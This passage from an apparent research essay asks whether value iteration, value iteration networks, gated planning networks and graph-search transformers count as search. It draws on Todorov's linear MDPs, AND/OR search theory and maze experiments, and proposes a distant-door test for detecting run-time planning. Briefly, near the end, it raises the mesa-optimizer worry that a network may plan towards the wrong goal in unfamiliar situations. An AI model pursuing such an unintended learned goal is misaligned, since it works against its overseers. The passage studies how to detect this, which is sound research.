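In these problems the agent starts with some default behaviour, usually a random walk, and chooses how far to change the probabilities of moving to each next state, rather than choosing from a list of actions. Let p(x′ | x) be the default probability of moving from state x to state x′, and u(x′ | x) the probability the agent chooses. Each state has a cost q(x). Changing the probabilities adds another cost, equal to the average of log(u/p) over the states the agent might move to. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which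 is zero when the agent keeps the default probabilities and grows as u departs from p.

The lowest expected total cost from a state, v(x), then satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum over all possible choices of u:

v(x) = q(x) + minᵤ Σₓ′ u(x′ | x) [ log( u(x′ | x) / p(x′ | x) ) + v(x′) ]

Todorov replaces the cost v with a "desirability" z(x) = e^(−v(x)), which is high where the remaining cost is low. The bracket then becomes log(u / (p z)). Apart from a constant, the sum is now the divergence between u and the product p·z, after rescaling that product so that it adds up to 1. A divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best choice of u must be the rescaled product, and the program doesn't have to try any others. Substituting this choice back into the equation removes the minimum:

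z(x) = e^(−q(x)) Σₓ′ p(x′ | x) z(x′)

This equation is linear in z. To apply it to the corridor, suppose that the default is to step left or right with equal probability, that the goal costs nothing, and that every other cell costs log 2, or about 0.69. The factor e^(−q) is then one half, so each cell's desirability is half the average of its neighbours'. (A step left from A still leads back to A, so A counts as its own left neighbour.) The goal has desirability 1, and substitution gives the rest:

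| Cell | Desirability | Probability of stepping right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/153 | 75% |
| B | 3/153 | 92% |
| C | 11/153 | 93% |
| D | 41/153 | 93% |

The last column comes from the formula for the best u. In A, for example, the neighbours' desirabilities are in the ratio 1 to 3, so the agent should step right three times out of four. The calculation produces this optimal behaviour without comparing one action with another.

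Todorov tested the method on a problem where a car has to climb a hill and park. Repeatedly applying the linear equation was about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, and the car drove equally well. He also used the method to estimate shortest paths in a network of 190,914 internet routers. Rounding the estimates down gave the exact path length for every router, and the method was about five times faster than dynamic programming.

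However, most planning problems are not of this kind. The method requires that the cost of steering be a divergence and that the agent be able to cause only transitions that could also happen by chance. The equation stays linear for total cost but not for discounted cost, so the method doesn't apply directly to the original corridor. It finds shortest paths only in the limit as the cost of each state grows, and if that cost is too large, some desirabilities become too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Todorov could only approximately convert an ordinary machine-repair problem into the linear form, and the resulting policy performed 0.9% worse than the optimal one.

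Todorov's result proves that optimal planning is possible without comparing actions, but it doesn't show that value iteration works this way. He describes the ordinary approach as an "exhaustive search over actions", which his formula replaces. By that description, value iteration does a small search in every cell.

### Have the plans been compared anyway?

The main objection to the narrow view starts from the small search in each update, which takes the maximum over a cell's actions. If all values start at zero, then after k sweeps a cell's value is exactly the reward from the best possible k steps. Taking the maximum in each cell eliminates every worse alternative along the way, often hundreds at a time. Defenders of the objection conclude that value iteration implicitly compares all the k-step plans, and that it should still count as search even though it does this efficiently.

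In *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*, Dietterich and Bennett study programs that generate possible solutions and test each one. They improve these programs by moving information from the test into the generator. For example, a program that lists the even numbers below 100 can count in twos instead of generating every number and testing whether it divides by two. The missing comparisons in value iteration can be described in the same way. The test "does this plan earn the most reward?" has moved into the construction of the value map, so any plan read off the finished map has effectively passed it already.

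The reply is that every method guaranteed to find the best answer compares the alternatives in this implicit sense, so if implicit comparison were enough, all such methods would count as search. For example, someone can use algebra to find that (x − 3)² is smallest when x is 3 without considering any other value of x. Counting in twos isn't a search for even numbers, even though it implicitly rejects every odd number.

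Todorov's equation strengthens this reply. He shows that a state's desirability is an average over every random route from that state to the goal, with less weight on routes that have a higher total state cost. In the corridor, the direct route from A contributes 1/256 to A's desirability of 1/153, and the rest comes from infinitely many routes that wander back and forth. Solving four linear equations by substitution takes all these routes into account, but few people would say that it searches through them.

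Sorting is a closer comparison, because it involves explicit choices. Ten names have 3,628,800 possible orders. Bogosort shuffles the names at random until they happen to be in alphabetical order, so it clearly generates and tests candidates. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, needs at most 25 comparisons between pairs of names. Its first comparison rules out half of the possible orders, much as one Bellman update can rule out 512 action sequences. We don't usually say that merge sort searches the space of orders, even though its comparisons eliminate most of them.

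No one disputes that value iteration gets the same answer as exhaustive enumeration, but that equivalence alone doesn't make it a search through plans.

But the reply doesn't show that value iteration belongs with elimination. Value iteration scores options and rejects some of them in every cell, which elimination never does. Once the values in the corridor have settled, a step right from A scores 0.729 and a step left scores 0.656, which is the exact value of bumping into the wall once and then walking to the goal. The program calculates both scores, compares them and discards the lower one. Vendrov remarks that an infinitely efficient search would just be optimal control, because it would never consider suboptimal actions, but value iteration considers them in every sweep.

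How search-like the VIN is on Vendrov's spectrum depends on what counts as a candidate. On a 16×16 map, the VIN of Tamar and colleagues computes 51,200 channel scores before it outputs a move. Vendrov gives the game-playing program AlphaZero as an example of a system that searches, and says it considers tens of thousands of positions per move. The VIN is in the same range if each action score counts as evaluating a candidate, but it evaluates no candidates if only complete plans count. Vendrov's spectrum gives no rule for choosing between these counts. He can't require complete plans without changing where A*, one of his central examples, falls on the spectrum, because A* also works mostly with partial routes.

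The most defensible version of the narrow view is that value iteration selects actions but not plans. It makes many selections, each among a few one-step alternatives, and an equation links them. This is less like elimination than the view's supporters would like, but it also differs from proposing routes and choosing the best.

Vendrov later weakened the case for the narrow view. When another participant took him to mean that a searching system literally iterates through solutions, he replied that he meant a system that behaves roughly "as if" it does, especially in situations unlike its training. Value iteration easily meets this looser definition, because its values always match those of an exhaustive comparison. Since the definition is about behaviour, a person who adopts it can no longer use value iteration's inner workings to argue that it isn't search.

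### The gated network has no maximum

The remaining reason to call value iteration partly a search is that it takes a maximum in each cell. A gated path planning network (GPPN) doesn't take this maximum, so on a narrow definition, the case for calling it a search is weaker than for a VIN. The case for a VIN is in turn weaker than for exact value iteration, because a VIN's channels need not stand for moves.

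A lack of evidence that a GPPN searches shouldn't count as evidence for elimination, and it doesn't show that the GPPN solves an equation instead. For exact value iteration, we know the equation, that it has one solution, and how much closer each sweep gets to it. We know none of this for a trained GPPN, and we don't know where it falls on Vendrov's spectrum.

Todorov's result shows that the missing maximum proves little about planning. His linear equation replaces each cell's desirability with a weighted sum over its neighbours, multiplied by a number that depends on the cell. A convolution can compute the weighted sum and a gate can do the multiplication, so a network without any maximum could in principle compute optimal behaviour for his class of problems and approximate shortest routes. There is no evidence that GPPNs learn to do this, and a practical obstacle is that the network would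 have to distinguish very small numbers. In a 20-cell version of the corridor above, the desirability of the farthest cell would be about one 217-billionth of the goal's.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, a GPPN with 11×11 kernels found the shortest route from 93.0% of cells in four-direction mazes after only five rounds. Five sweeps of ordinary value iteration would have found only routes of up to five steps, and a VIN with 3×3 kernels needed 20 rounds to reach a similar score (93.4%). A round of this GPPN therefore can't simply be one sweep of value iteration, and must combine information from several steps of the maze at once. The network might do that by comparing short stretches of route, by a calculation like Todorov's, or by using learned patterns in the shape of the walls. Only the first would be search in the narrow sense, and we can't tell from the accuracy scores which one the network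 uses.

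## The view that no sharp line separates the two

The fourth view holds that we don't have to choose between search and solving for values, because search gradually becomes dynamic programming in one direction and stored rules in the other. The best evidence for the link with dynamic programming comes from research on constraint problems, where textbooks separate the two methods but they can turn out to perform the same computation.

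### Search and inference in constraint problems

Solving a constraint problem means finding values for several variables that together satisfy every constraint. Dechter (2013), in *Processing Probabilistic and Deterministic Graphical Models*, gives the example of colouring a map of eight countries with three colours so that no two neighbours share a colour. Each country is a variable and each colour is a possible value. Constraint problems belong to a larger family called graphical models, in which every rule or score involves only some of the variables.

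Dechter divides the algorithms for such problems into two classes. Search-based algorithms fix a variable to a value, such as red for France, and work on the smaller problem that remains. Inference-based algorithms work on the whole problem and repeatedly deduce something new from it. The standard example is variable elimination, a form of dynamic programming that removes one variable at a time and replaces it with a table of its effects on the others. Search can run in very little memory, while these tables can become enormous when many variables interact.

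Mateescu and Dechter (2012), in *The Relationship Between AND/OR Search and Variable Elimination*, found "no principled difference" between variable elimination and search that remembers its results, apart from the order in which they do the work. They compared the two using a structure called an AND/OR search space.

Once France has a colour on the map, the other countries fall into three groups that no longer affect each other: Portugal and Spain; Italy and Switzerland; and Belgium, Luxembourg and Holland. In an AND/OR tree, the program chooses a value for a variable at each OR node and must solve all the separate groups at each AND node. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to colour all eight countries with three colours, legal or not, but solving the groups separately for each colour of France gives only 3 × (9 + 9 + 27) = 135 combinations.

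The same subproblem may still appear in several places in the tree. If the program stores and reuses each answer (caching), those places merge and the tree becomes a graph. Mateescu and Dechter compared search and elimination on this graph.

### A chain of three variables

Suppose someone is planning a meal with a starter, a main course and a dessert, and wants the highest total score. The main course has to suit both the starter and the dessert, but those two don't have to suit each other, so the three courses are variables that form a chain.

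| Starter and main | Score | Main and dessert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, fish | 3 | Fish, cake | 1 |
| Soup, pasta | 1 | Fish, fruit | 5 |
| Salad, fish | 2 | Pasta, cake | 3 |
| Salad, pasta | 4 | Pasta, fruit | 2 |

A search program starts with soup, then tries fish, then both desserts. It finds that the best dessert after fish scores 5, stores this, and gives soup and fish a total of 8. It then tries soup and pasta, finds that the best dessert after pasta scores 3, and gets a total of 4. When it moves on to salad, it already has both dessert scores, so it only has to add 2 + 5 and 4 + 3. Both totals are 7, so the best meal is soup, fish and fruit, with 8.

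Variable elimination starts with the dessert, making a table of the best dessert score for each main course, which is 5 for fish and 3 for pasta. It then eliminates the main course by making a table of the best total for each starter, which is 8 for soup and 7 for salad. Both programs use each of the eight scores once and calculate the same intermediate numbers. Without caching, the search would look up 12 scores, because it would work out the best desserts again for salad.

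Mateescu and Dechter prove in general that the two methods explore exactly the same graph if both use the same fixed order of variables, the search caches fully, no combination of values is forbidden, and the task requires taking every solution into account. Their theorem describes variable elimination as a bottom-up, breadth-first search of that graph. In *AND/OR Search Spaces for Graphical Models*, Dechter claims more broadly that most algorithmic advances in probabilistic inference can be viewed as searching an AND/OR tree or graph.

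The theorem covers only variables with a finite number of values, so it doesn't turn Gauss–Jordan elimination into a search. That method, which is Vendrov's example of one that isn't search, never tries out a value for an unknown.

### The differences that remain

The theorem is about which parts of the graph the methods explore, so their memory use can still differ. On a chain, elimination can discard each table once it has made the next, but depth-first search with caching can't. On other problems, search needs less memory. Mateescu and Dechter describe one with three equal groups of variables, in which every variable in the first group is linked to every other variable. With 60 two-valued variables, search would never reuse a cached answer, so it can run without caching and hold only about 40 values at a time. Elimination takes a similar amount of time but needs a table of 2²⁰ (about a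 million) entries.

Search and elimination differ more when some combinations are forbidden. Suppose A, B and C are whole numbers from 1 to 3, and A must be less than B and B less than C. The only solution is 1, 2, 3. A search that starts with A never tries B = 1, because no value of A is smaller, but it does try B = 3, which cannot work. Elimination that starts with C rules out B = 3 immediately but keeps B = 1 for longer. Mateescu and Dechter prove that, with forbidden combinations, neither method is better in general.

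Starting at the wrong end can create far more work. In a variation on another of their examples, ten people must either all stand or each take a separate seat, but there are only nine seats. An eleventh person will come only if everyone stands. A search that starts with the first ten people may try all 362,880 ways of seating nine of them before it tries having everyone stand. Elimination that starts with the eleventh person finds the answer at once.

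Search can also change its variable order based on what it has found, but variable elimination needs a fixed order. When the task is to find the best solution, search can use branch and bound, which abandons a partial solution if, even by an optimistic estimate, completing it can't beat the best solution found so far. Marinescu and Dechter extended this method to AND/OR trees. Branch and bound can skip solutions, so the equivalence theorem doesn't apply to it.

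Planning over a fixed number of steps resembles planning the meal, except that the agent chooses a cell at each step instead of a dish for each course. A Bellman update finds the best continuation from every cell, just as elimination finds the best dessert for every main course. But an agent can't jump between distant cells, so many combinations of cells are impossible, and it matters whether the computation works forward or backward. In the 20-cell corridor, a merged tree working forward from the agent took 420 action evaluations, while value iteration took 800. Value iteration that runs until the values settle has no fixed last step, so it fits the theorem less closely.

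Still, it is hard to say where search turns into dynamic programming. *AND/OR Search Spaces and Algorithms for Graphical Models*, a textbook chapter, describes AO(i), an algorithm that caches a subproblem's answer only if it depends on at most i earlier variables. With i = 0, it is a plain tree search. Raising i uses more memory and less time, until the algorithm caches everything worth caching. In the meal example, the best dessert depends only on the main course, so changing i from 0 to 1 reduces the number of lookups from 12 to 8. Few people would say that this change stops the program from searching, yet it now does the same work as variable elimination.

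### Starting value iteration from a learned guess

The line between search and stored rules is also blurred because value iteration reaches the right answer from any starting values. A network could therefore learn to guess the values from a map and use sweeps only to correct the guess. A perfect guess would need no sweeps, whereas starting from all zeros in the four-cell corridor takes four.

Suppose the discount is 0.9 and no value in the guess is off by more than 0.5. Each sweep cuts the largest possible error by 10%, so after ten sweeps the remaining error is at most 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17. The same calculation gives the number of sweeps that guarantees an error of at most 0.01:

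| Largest error in the guess | Sweeps needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0 |

The same design can therefore combine stored knowledge and propagation in any proportion. A network with a poor initial guess and 44 sweeps does almost all of its planning at run time, while one with an excellent guess and no sweeps works like a stored rule. There is no obvious number of sweeps at which the network starts to search.

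The size of the error doesn't fully determine the proportion, though. In the four-cell corridor, the correct values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A guess of half of each value is off by up to 0.5, but an agent acting on it would move right in every cell without any sweeps. Another guess might be correct in three cells but 0.5 too high in A. An agent acting on that guess would move left in both A and B, and the values would take five sweeps to settle, one more than if they had started at zero.

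### Several design choices in place of one distinction

If there are borderline cases in both directions, asking several narrower questions may be more useful than asking whether a method is search. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach, describing planning and reinforcement learning methods as variations on one procedure. A program picks a state, tries one or more sequences of actions from there, works back from the results to a better estimate of the state's value, and stores that estimate. The methods differ in how they carry out each step.

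Moerland and colleagues classify value iteration in detail and discuss A* more briefly. They don't classify a purely reactive policy, which outputs an action without looking ahead, but it is easy to add for comparison:

| Design choice | Value iteration | A* | Reactive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it use a model when planning? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which states does the answer cover? | All | Those reached from the start | All |
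| What are the initial estimates? | Usually the same for every state | Cost estimates | None |
| How does it choose where to work next? | Fixed order | Most promising path first | It doesn't |
| How far does it look ahead from a state? | One step | As far as the paths found so far | No steps |
| What does it use for the value beyond that? | Stored value | Cost estimate | Nothing |
| How does it combine the options? | Keeps the best action | Keeps the cheapest path | It doesn't |

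Value iteration resembles A* in some rows of the table and a reactive policy in others. It uses a model and keeps the best of several options, as A* does, but it also provides an action for every state, as a reactive policy does. Unlike both, it works through the states in a fixed order. The table contains every fact the other three views appeal to, and none of those facts is in dispute.

The row about the value beyond the look-ahead also shows that tree search uses stored knowledge. The chess program Deep Blue used an evaluation function that people had designed, while AlphaZero learned one. In Moerland and colleagues' comparison, AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, makes 1,600 trials from each position. With no trials, it would have to choose its move using only what its network had already learned. Changing the number of trials therefore shifts the program between using stored rules and searching,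 much as changing the number of sweeps does.

Moerland and colleagues treat "planning" and "search" as names for the same field, but they still separate it from reinforcement learning. They define planning methods as those that use a model but store only a temporary answer for some of the states. Methods that permanently store an answer for all states count as reinforcement learning. By this definition, value iteration is "model-based reinforcement learning", not planning, although Moerland and colleagues also call dynamic programming a bridge between planning and reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto's broader definition of planning clearly includes value iteration. A value iteration network (VIN) fits neither of Moerland and colleagues' categories well, because its value map covers every cell but lasts only until the agent has moved.

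### Is "search" still a useful word?

Some alignment researchers doubt that "search" is worth defining. One of them broke search algorithms into smaller operations, such as generating, evaluating, comparing and merging options. A definition broad enough to include every plausible search algorithm required little more than a process that starts with some options, repeatedly produces new sets of options, and ends with a choice. The researcher judged this too broad to help anyone find search inside a network. Many of the processes that fit it also wouldn't reveal an overall goal, which was the reason for looking. The researcher suggested looking for the individual operations instead.

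Those narrower questions have clear answers for value iteration. It evaluates and compares actions in every cell and merges all the routes that pass through the same cell, but it never generates a complete route. The design of a gated path planning network (GPPN) isn't enough to answer any of these questions. Asking them is still more informative than giving a yes or no, and researchers can use them to decide what to look for in the trained weights.

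An earlier post, *Searching for Search*, suggests asking instead where a process's optimization comes from. If a process picks one solution from 2ᴺ candidates, we can say that it does N bits of optimization. The four-cell corridor has sixteen possible policies, so choosing one takes four bits, one for each cell. When value iteration starts from zeros, the sweeps provide all four. When it starts from a perfect guess, the bits come from whatever produced the guess, which in a trained network would be its training. The guess that was wrong only in A got two of the four choices right, and the sweeps had to correct the other two.

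Bits can also come from how a system represents the problem. The post gives the example of master chess players, who remember positions well because they treat familiar groups of pieces as single units. They lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Their representation leaves out most of the possible arrangements that don't occur in real games, so much of the narrowing has happened before they consider a move. Similarly, the designers of the VIN gave it one value per cell, so in the 20-cell corridor it computes 20 values instead of comparing a million action sequences.

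Counting bits isn't enough to identify search. An image classifier also reduces a vast number of possible pictures to a single label, and the post notes that this doesn't seem to be the worrying kind of optimization. The useful part of the proposal is asking where the narrowing happens. One could run a VIN on maps where the goal is in an unfamiliar place and compare its choices after each round of updates with its final choices. If the early choices were already right before information from the goal could have arrived, something other than propagation would have to explain them.

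### What a continuum leaves of the distinction

A program that simulates a million action sequences is clearly doing something different from one that looks up a stored answer, even though a series of small changes connects them. Value iteration that starts from zeros is at the same end of this continuum as exhaustive search, because it has no stored answer for the map and works out every choice at run time. The continuum therefore doesn't support the idea that value iteration is only partly planning.

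The boundary between search and dynamic programming is harder to defend. When a program must consider every solution in a fixed order and none is ruled out, search with full caching explores the same things as dynamic programming. The remaining differences are the direction of work and the use of memory, and neither seems important enough to justify calling only one of them search. I think the distinction disappears in this case. It survives for methods that choose what to examine next based on what they have found, because they can skip work that a fixed procedure must do. This makes A* a better example of search than value iteration, but it also counts against exhaustively listing plans, which most people would readily call search.

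If search is a matter of degree, the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer is hard to apply, because it sorts systems into those that search and those that don't. One could instead ask how much of a network's narrowing happens at run time, but the answer may vary from map to map. On familiar maps, a learned guess might be so good that the sweeps change almost nothing and the network looks like a collection of stored rules, while on an unfamiliar map the guess would be poor and the same sweeps would do most of the narrowing. A researcher who tested the network only on familiar maps would underestimate how much it plans, and planning towards the wrong goal is most worrying in unfamiliar situations.

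## Whether purely local updates can solve a global problem

In a value iteration network (VIN) or a gated path planning network (GPPN), every cell applies the same fixed formula to the numbers around it. One could argue that neither network therefore searches. Training stored the formula in the weights, and the formula maps a local situation to a local response. With 3×3 kernels, its inputs come from at most one cell away. A network built only from such formulas would be a collection of stored rules, however good its routes are.

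The argument fails because a local rule can produce an answer that depends on distant information. People add long numbers one column at a time, using only two digits and a carry. Yet adding 1 to 49,999 changes the first digit, and adding 1 to 49,989 does not, so the first digit of the answer depends on digits several places away. In the four-cell corridor, A's value likewise comes to depend on a goal four steps away, although each update involves only neighbouring cells. Training stores the update rather than the move. The instructions for A* are also fixed in advance, and people don't call A* a set of stored rules for that reason.

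Local updates do need time, however, and this makes the argument partly testable.

### How far information travels

With 3×3 kernels, information moves one cell per round. Lee and colleagues calculate that after K rounds, a cell's output can depend on a (3 + 2K) × (3 + 2K) window of cells. Five rounds give a 13×13 window, which extends six cells in each direction.

If two mazes are identical inside the window, but a wall outside it makes left the best first move in one and right the best in the other, the network does the same calculation for both and must get at least one wrong. With too few rounds, it can only rely on what was usually true in its training mazes.

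Value iteration can need more sweeps than it takes for each cell's window to cover the whole maze. The window grows in straight lines, even across walls, but value iteration needs one sweep for each step of the route. In a 15×15 maze, every cell's window covers all the other cells after 13 rounds, but a winding route of 30 steps still takes 30 sweeps.

Lee and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of rounds on 15×15 mazes with moves in four directions. With 3×3 kernels, the networks found a shortest route from the following percentages of cells:

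| Rounds | VIN | GPPN |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.6% | 66.2% |
| 10 | 79.0% | 91.2% |
| 15 | 91.3% | 95.3% |
| 20 | 93.4% | 97.4% |
| 30 | 71.2% | 97.6% |

The rise up to 20 rounds is expected if information about the goal has to travel. But the GPPN's score after five rounds is surprisingly high. If starting cells and goals are spread evenly over the maze, the goal is inside the window for only about half of the pairs, so the network must also have found shortest routes from many cells that initially had no information about the goal.

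Some of those first moves don't require a guess. At a dead end there is only one way out, and the agent has to take it if the window shows that the goal isn't in the passage. For other moves, a guess is likely to be right. In a maze with few walls, an agent in the top-left corner with no goal in its window can go right or down, and either move usually starts a shortest route. Lee and colleagues deleted a random proportion of the walls in each maze, so the mazes ranged from dense to almost open. A score of 66.2% therefore doesn't mean that the network worked out 66.2% of the routes by propagation.

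### What wider kernels can replace

A wider kernel carries information further per round. With five rounds, the GPPN's score rose from 66.2% with 3×3 kernels to 86.5% with 5×5, 90.8% with 7×7, 92.4% with 9×9 and 93.0% with 11×11.

Width replaces only some of the rounds, though. Ten rounds with 3×3 kernels carry information as far as five rounds with 5×5 kernels, but the GPPN scored 91.2% with the former and 86.5% with the latter. The same comparison at a distance of 15 cells gives 95.3% for more rounds and 90.8% for wider kernels, and at 20 cells it gives 97.4% and 92.4%. (The VIN is less consistent. At ten cells, it did better with the wider kernels, by 87.7% to 79.0%.)

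Extra rounds also helped after information had had enough time to cross the whole maze. With an 11×11 kernel, crossing takes at most three rounds, yet the GPPN's score with these kernels rose from 93.0% with five rounds to 99.2% with 20. The later rounds must be using information that has already arrived. They may be working out distances along winding routes, but they could also be doing other calculations, since each round gives the network more computation of any kind.

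### Why more rounds sometimes hurt

The VIN's fall from 93.4% to 71.2% between 20 and 30 rounds is puzzling if the network performs value iteration, because extra sweeps of exact value iteration on a maze don't change a cell's value once it is correct. In mazes where the agent had to turn before moving in a new direction, the VIN's score with wide 11×11 kernels fell even further, from 87.9% with five rounds to 23.0% with 15, and training broke down at 30. With 3×3 kernels in the same mazes, however, the score rose steadily from 74.8% with five rounds to 98.4% with 30.

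These drops may reflect trouble in training rather than a fault in how a VIN plans. Each score in the table comes from a separately trained network, so the 30-round VIN isn't the 20-round VIN run for ten more rounds. Lee and colleagues saw VIN training fluctuate, especially with kernels wider than 3×3, so a low score might come from a network that never learned properly.

The updates themselves could also cause the decline. A VIN's values need not settle, and Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022) warn in *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* that each extra round may move them further from a settled state. One could separate the two explanations by running a VIN that scores well with 20 rounds for 30 rounds, without retraining it. If its score held up, training would be the cause. Zhao and colleagues found VINs surprisingly insensitive to the number of rounds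 in their own mazes, so the decline doesn't seem inherent to the design.

### Training networks to propagate further

Long routes need many rounds, and ordinary training uses more memory with each one. It corrects the weights by working backwards through every round, so it has to store all their results. On a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, Zhao and colleagues' version of the GPPN ran out of memory with 80 rounds on 27×27 mazes and with 50 rounds on 49×49 mazes.

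They avoided this with implicit differentiation, which needs only the settled values. When a step right in the corridor succeeded only 80% of the time, D's value satisfied V = 0.8 + 0.18V. Suppose the training program has to calculate how much V changes per unit change in the 0.8. Following the effect through the rounds gives 1 + 0.18 + 0.18² + …, with one more term for each round. But the settled V satisfies the equation, so its rate of change x must satisfy x = 1 + 0.18x. That gives x = 1/0.82, or about 1.22, with no record of the earlier rounds. For a whole map, the program has to solve a large set of such linear equations. About 15 iterations were enough on every map size from 15×15 to 49×49, however many rounds the network had run.

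With this training, the gated network achieved near-perfect success on 49×49 mazes with 80 rounds and on 75×75 mazes with 120. Neither an ordinary VIN nor one trained by implicit differentiation had meaningful success on the 75×75 mazes. A network can therefore propagate information over long distances without taking a maximum in each cell.

The method also makes a gated network more like an equation solver, because it relies on the updates settling. Settled values shouldn't depend on the starting values, so Zhao and colleagues supplied the map again in every round, unlike Lee and colleagues' GPPN. The network then iterates toward values that its own update leaves unchanged. Because this update is learned, the equation it solves may not be Bellman's.

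Wang and colleagues went much further in 2024, with a VIN that repeats its update 5,000 times. As described earlier, it computes separate transition weights for each cell from the map. On 100×100 mazes, the networks reached the goal within 10,000 steps in the following percentages of tasks:

| Shortest route | VIN | GPPN | Wang and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 600 steps | 45.1% | 75.7% | 99.98% |
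| 600 to 1,200 steps | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 1,200 to 1,800 steps | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

The comparison puts the GPPN at a disadvantage, because it could run for only 600 rounds before memory ran out. But a lack of rounds can't explain its results on 35×35 mazes, where Wang and colleagues also tried up to 600 rounds. The GPPN and the ordinary VIN both failed on every route of 200 to 300 steps, while Wang and colleagues' network succeeded on 99.8% of them. When they gave their network a single set of transition weights for all cells, its performance dropped sharply. Long-distance planning evidently needs a suitable update as well as enough rounds.

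It also needed a change to the training. Wang and colleagues checked the network's chosen move at every tenth round and at the end, but only after enough rounds for information from the goal to have arrived. On a 200-step route, they ignored its choices before round 200. Checking every round regardless of route length gave worse results than making no intermediate checks, possibly because a network penalised for wrong moves at round 10 of a 200-step problem learns to guess. The drawback is that this training requires knowing the length of the shortest route in advance.

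This network is the best counterexample to the argument from locality. One convolution with 324 weights, excluding any bias terms, turns each 3×3 patch of the map into transition weights, and values then pass only between neighbouring cells. That is too few weights to store the solutions to 100×100 mazes with routes of over a thousand steps.

Local rules can also carry over to maps larger than any in training. Nardelli and colleagues trained MVProp on 8×8 maps with moving obstacles, and it learned to handle 32×32 maps of the same kind, which a table of moves for 8×8 maps could not do. They note that larger maps should need more rounds, which a network can add without learning new weights because all rounds share the same ones.

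### Networks that combine distant results

Information can also propagate between points that aren't neighbours. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, each layer lets any position in the input take information directly from any other. Saparov and colleagues (*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, 2024) trained small transformers on graphs of points joined by one-way links. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next point on a path between them.

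They conclude that the network stores, for each point, a set of other points reachable from it. Each layer merges a point's set with the set of a point at its edge. In a chain numbered 1 to 9, point 1's set might first extend to point 2. Merging it with point 2's set extends it to point 3, merging that with point 3's set extends it to point 5, and one more merge extends it to point 9. The range can double with every layer. For a corridor of 20 steps, five merges after the first layer would be enough, whereas value iteration needs 20 sweeps. But each point has to store a whole set instead of a single number.

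To check this, Saparov and colleagues examined how the network processed 2,000 graphs it hadn't trained on. They changed the strength of individual connections between positions and recorded which ones affected the output. Then they altered one point label or position in the input at a time to see what information each connection relied on. The merging procedure accounted for almost all the examples in the trained networks but not in an untrained one. However, many of the merges didn't use the largest sets available, so doubling is an upper limit that not every layer reaches. A six-layer network trained on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

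Saparov and colleagues call this search throughout and say that the network searches from every point in parallel. Yet the network doesn't list and compare routes, and a set of reachable points doesn't record how to reach them. If that counts as search, then value iteration can't be ruled out for lacking candidate routes or for covering every starting point at once. This is evidence about how researchers use the word, though, and someone who requires candidate plans can say that they use it too broadly.

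A more recent theoretical paper, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026), combines this kind of propagation with a search that is explicit by any definition. It studies depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes and then backs up to try another. The transformer writes out each move, including the moves back. Before a move, its layers test which of the available points can reach the goal within a fixed number of steps. With k layers, where k is at least 3, that number is 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³, which is five for five layers and 129 for ten.

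With more layers, the network can thus avoid more dead ends in its written search, although Ma and Sojoudi caution that the test alone does not guarantee shortest routes or a faster search in the worst case. This fits the view that search and propagation lie on a continuum, since one design can shift work from visible trial and error to merging inside the network. So far, they have proved that suitable weights exist, but their proof that training can find such weights covers only a two-layer version without the extra look-ahead and with the first layer already fixed.

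### The distant-door test

Accuracy scores can't show directly whether a move depends on a distant part of the map. A better experiment would be to change the best first move by opening or closing a distant door, and to run the same trained network for different numbers of rounds.

For example, suppose a corridor forms a rectangular loop, 11 cells wide and 5 cells high. The agent is in the bottom row, one cell from the right-hand corner. The door is in the bottom-left corner, nine cells to the agent's left, and the goal is three cells above the door. With the door open, the shortest route goes left and takes 12 steps. With the door closed, the agent has to go right, which takes 16 steps.

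In exact value iteration from zeros, closing the door makes no difference to the agent's choice until sweep 12. Before then, left and right both score 0 in both maps. In sweep 12, value from the goal arrives through the open door and left becomes the better move. With the door closed, right becomes better in sweep 16. However, the door itself is only nine cells away, and a network with 3×3 kernels could respond to it after eight rounds, because its window then extends nine cells. The timing therefore gives a clue to the method:

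| First round in which the door affects the move | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 8 to 11 | Information spreads from the door itself, for example by marking dead ends |
| 12 | Value spreads from the goal, as in value iteration |
| Later than 12 | Slower propagation, or a learned preference that the values must first overcome |
| Never | A stored rule, such as "head straight for the goal" |

A single loop wouldn't be enough. Moving the door and the goal further away should delay the change by one round for each added step if the network performs value iteration, but by much less if it merges sets as the transformers do. As a control, the experimenter could open and close doors that don't affect the best route. In a VIN, the change might be less sharp, because value can pass through walls at a penalty.

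The experiments above come close to this test but differ in important ways. Lee and colleagues trained a new network for each number of rounds. Zhao and colleagues tested networks trained on 15×15 maps on larger maps, up to 99×99, but kept the number of rounds fixed. Success fell as the maps grew. Saparov and colleagues changed single items in the input and traced the effects layer by layer, but they studied transformers and did not use maps with doors. Researchers have also given a trained Sokoban network extra computing time, as the next section describes.

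In practice, a network trained to answer after 20 rounds may produce nonsense if stopped after 12, even if the right information has arrived. Wang and colleagues' network would be a good subject because its training already rewards correct moves at intermediate rounds.

If the argument from locality were right, the door would make no difference however long the network ran, or would make a difference only in layouts that resembled the training maps. On the view that search is whatever turns a goal into a plan, the network only has to choose correctly at some round. On the continuum view, the network's choice could change early in familiar layouts, where it relies heavily on learned patterns, and close to round 12 in unfamiliar ones.

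Whether value iteration is uninformed search or equation solving, we should expect a change at round 12, because both views describe the same computation. Defenders of either view would also expect the network to end up with the same move from any starting values. The test could show that a network works out its route at run time, and roughly how, but it wouldn't settle which view is right.

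## One Sokoban network described as search and as not search

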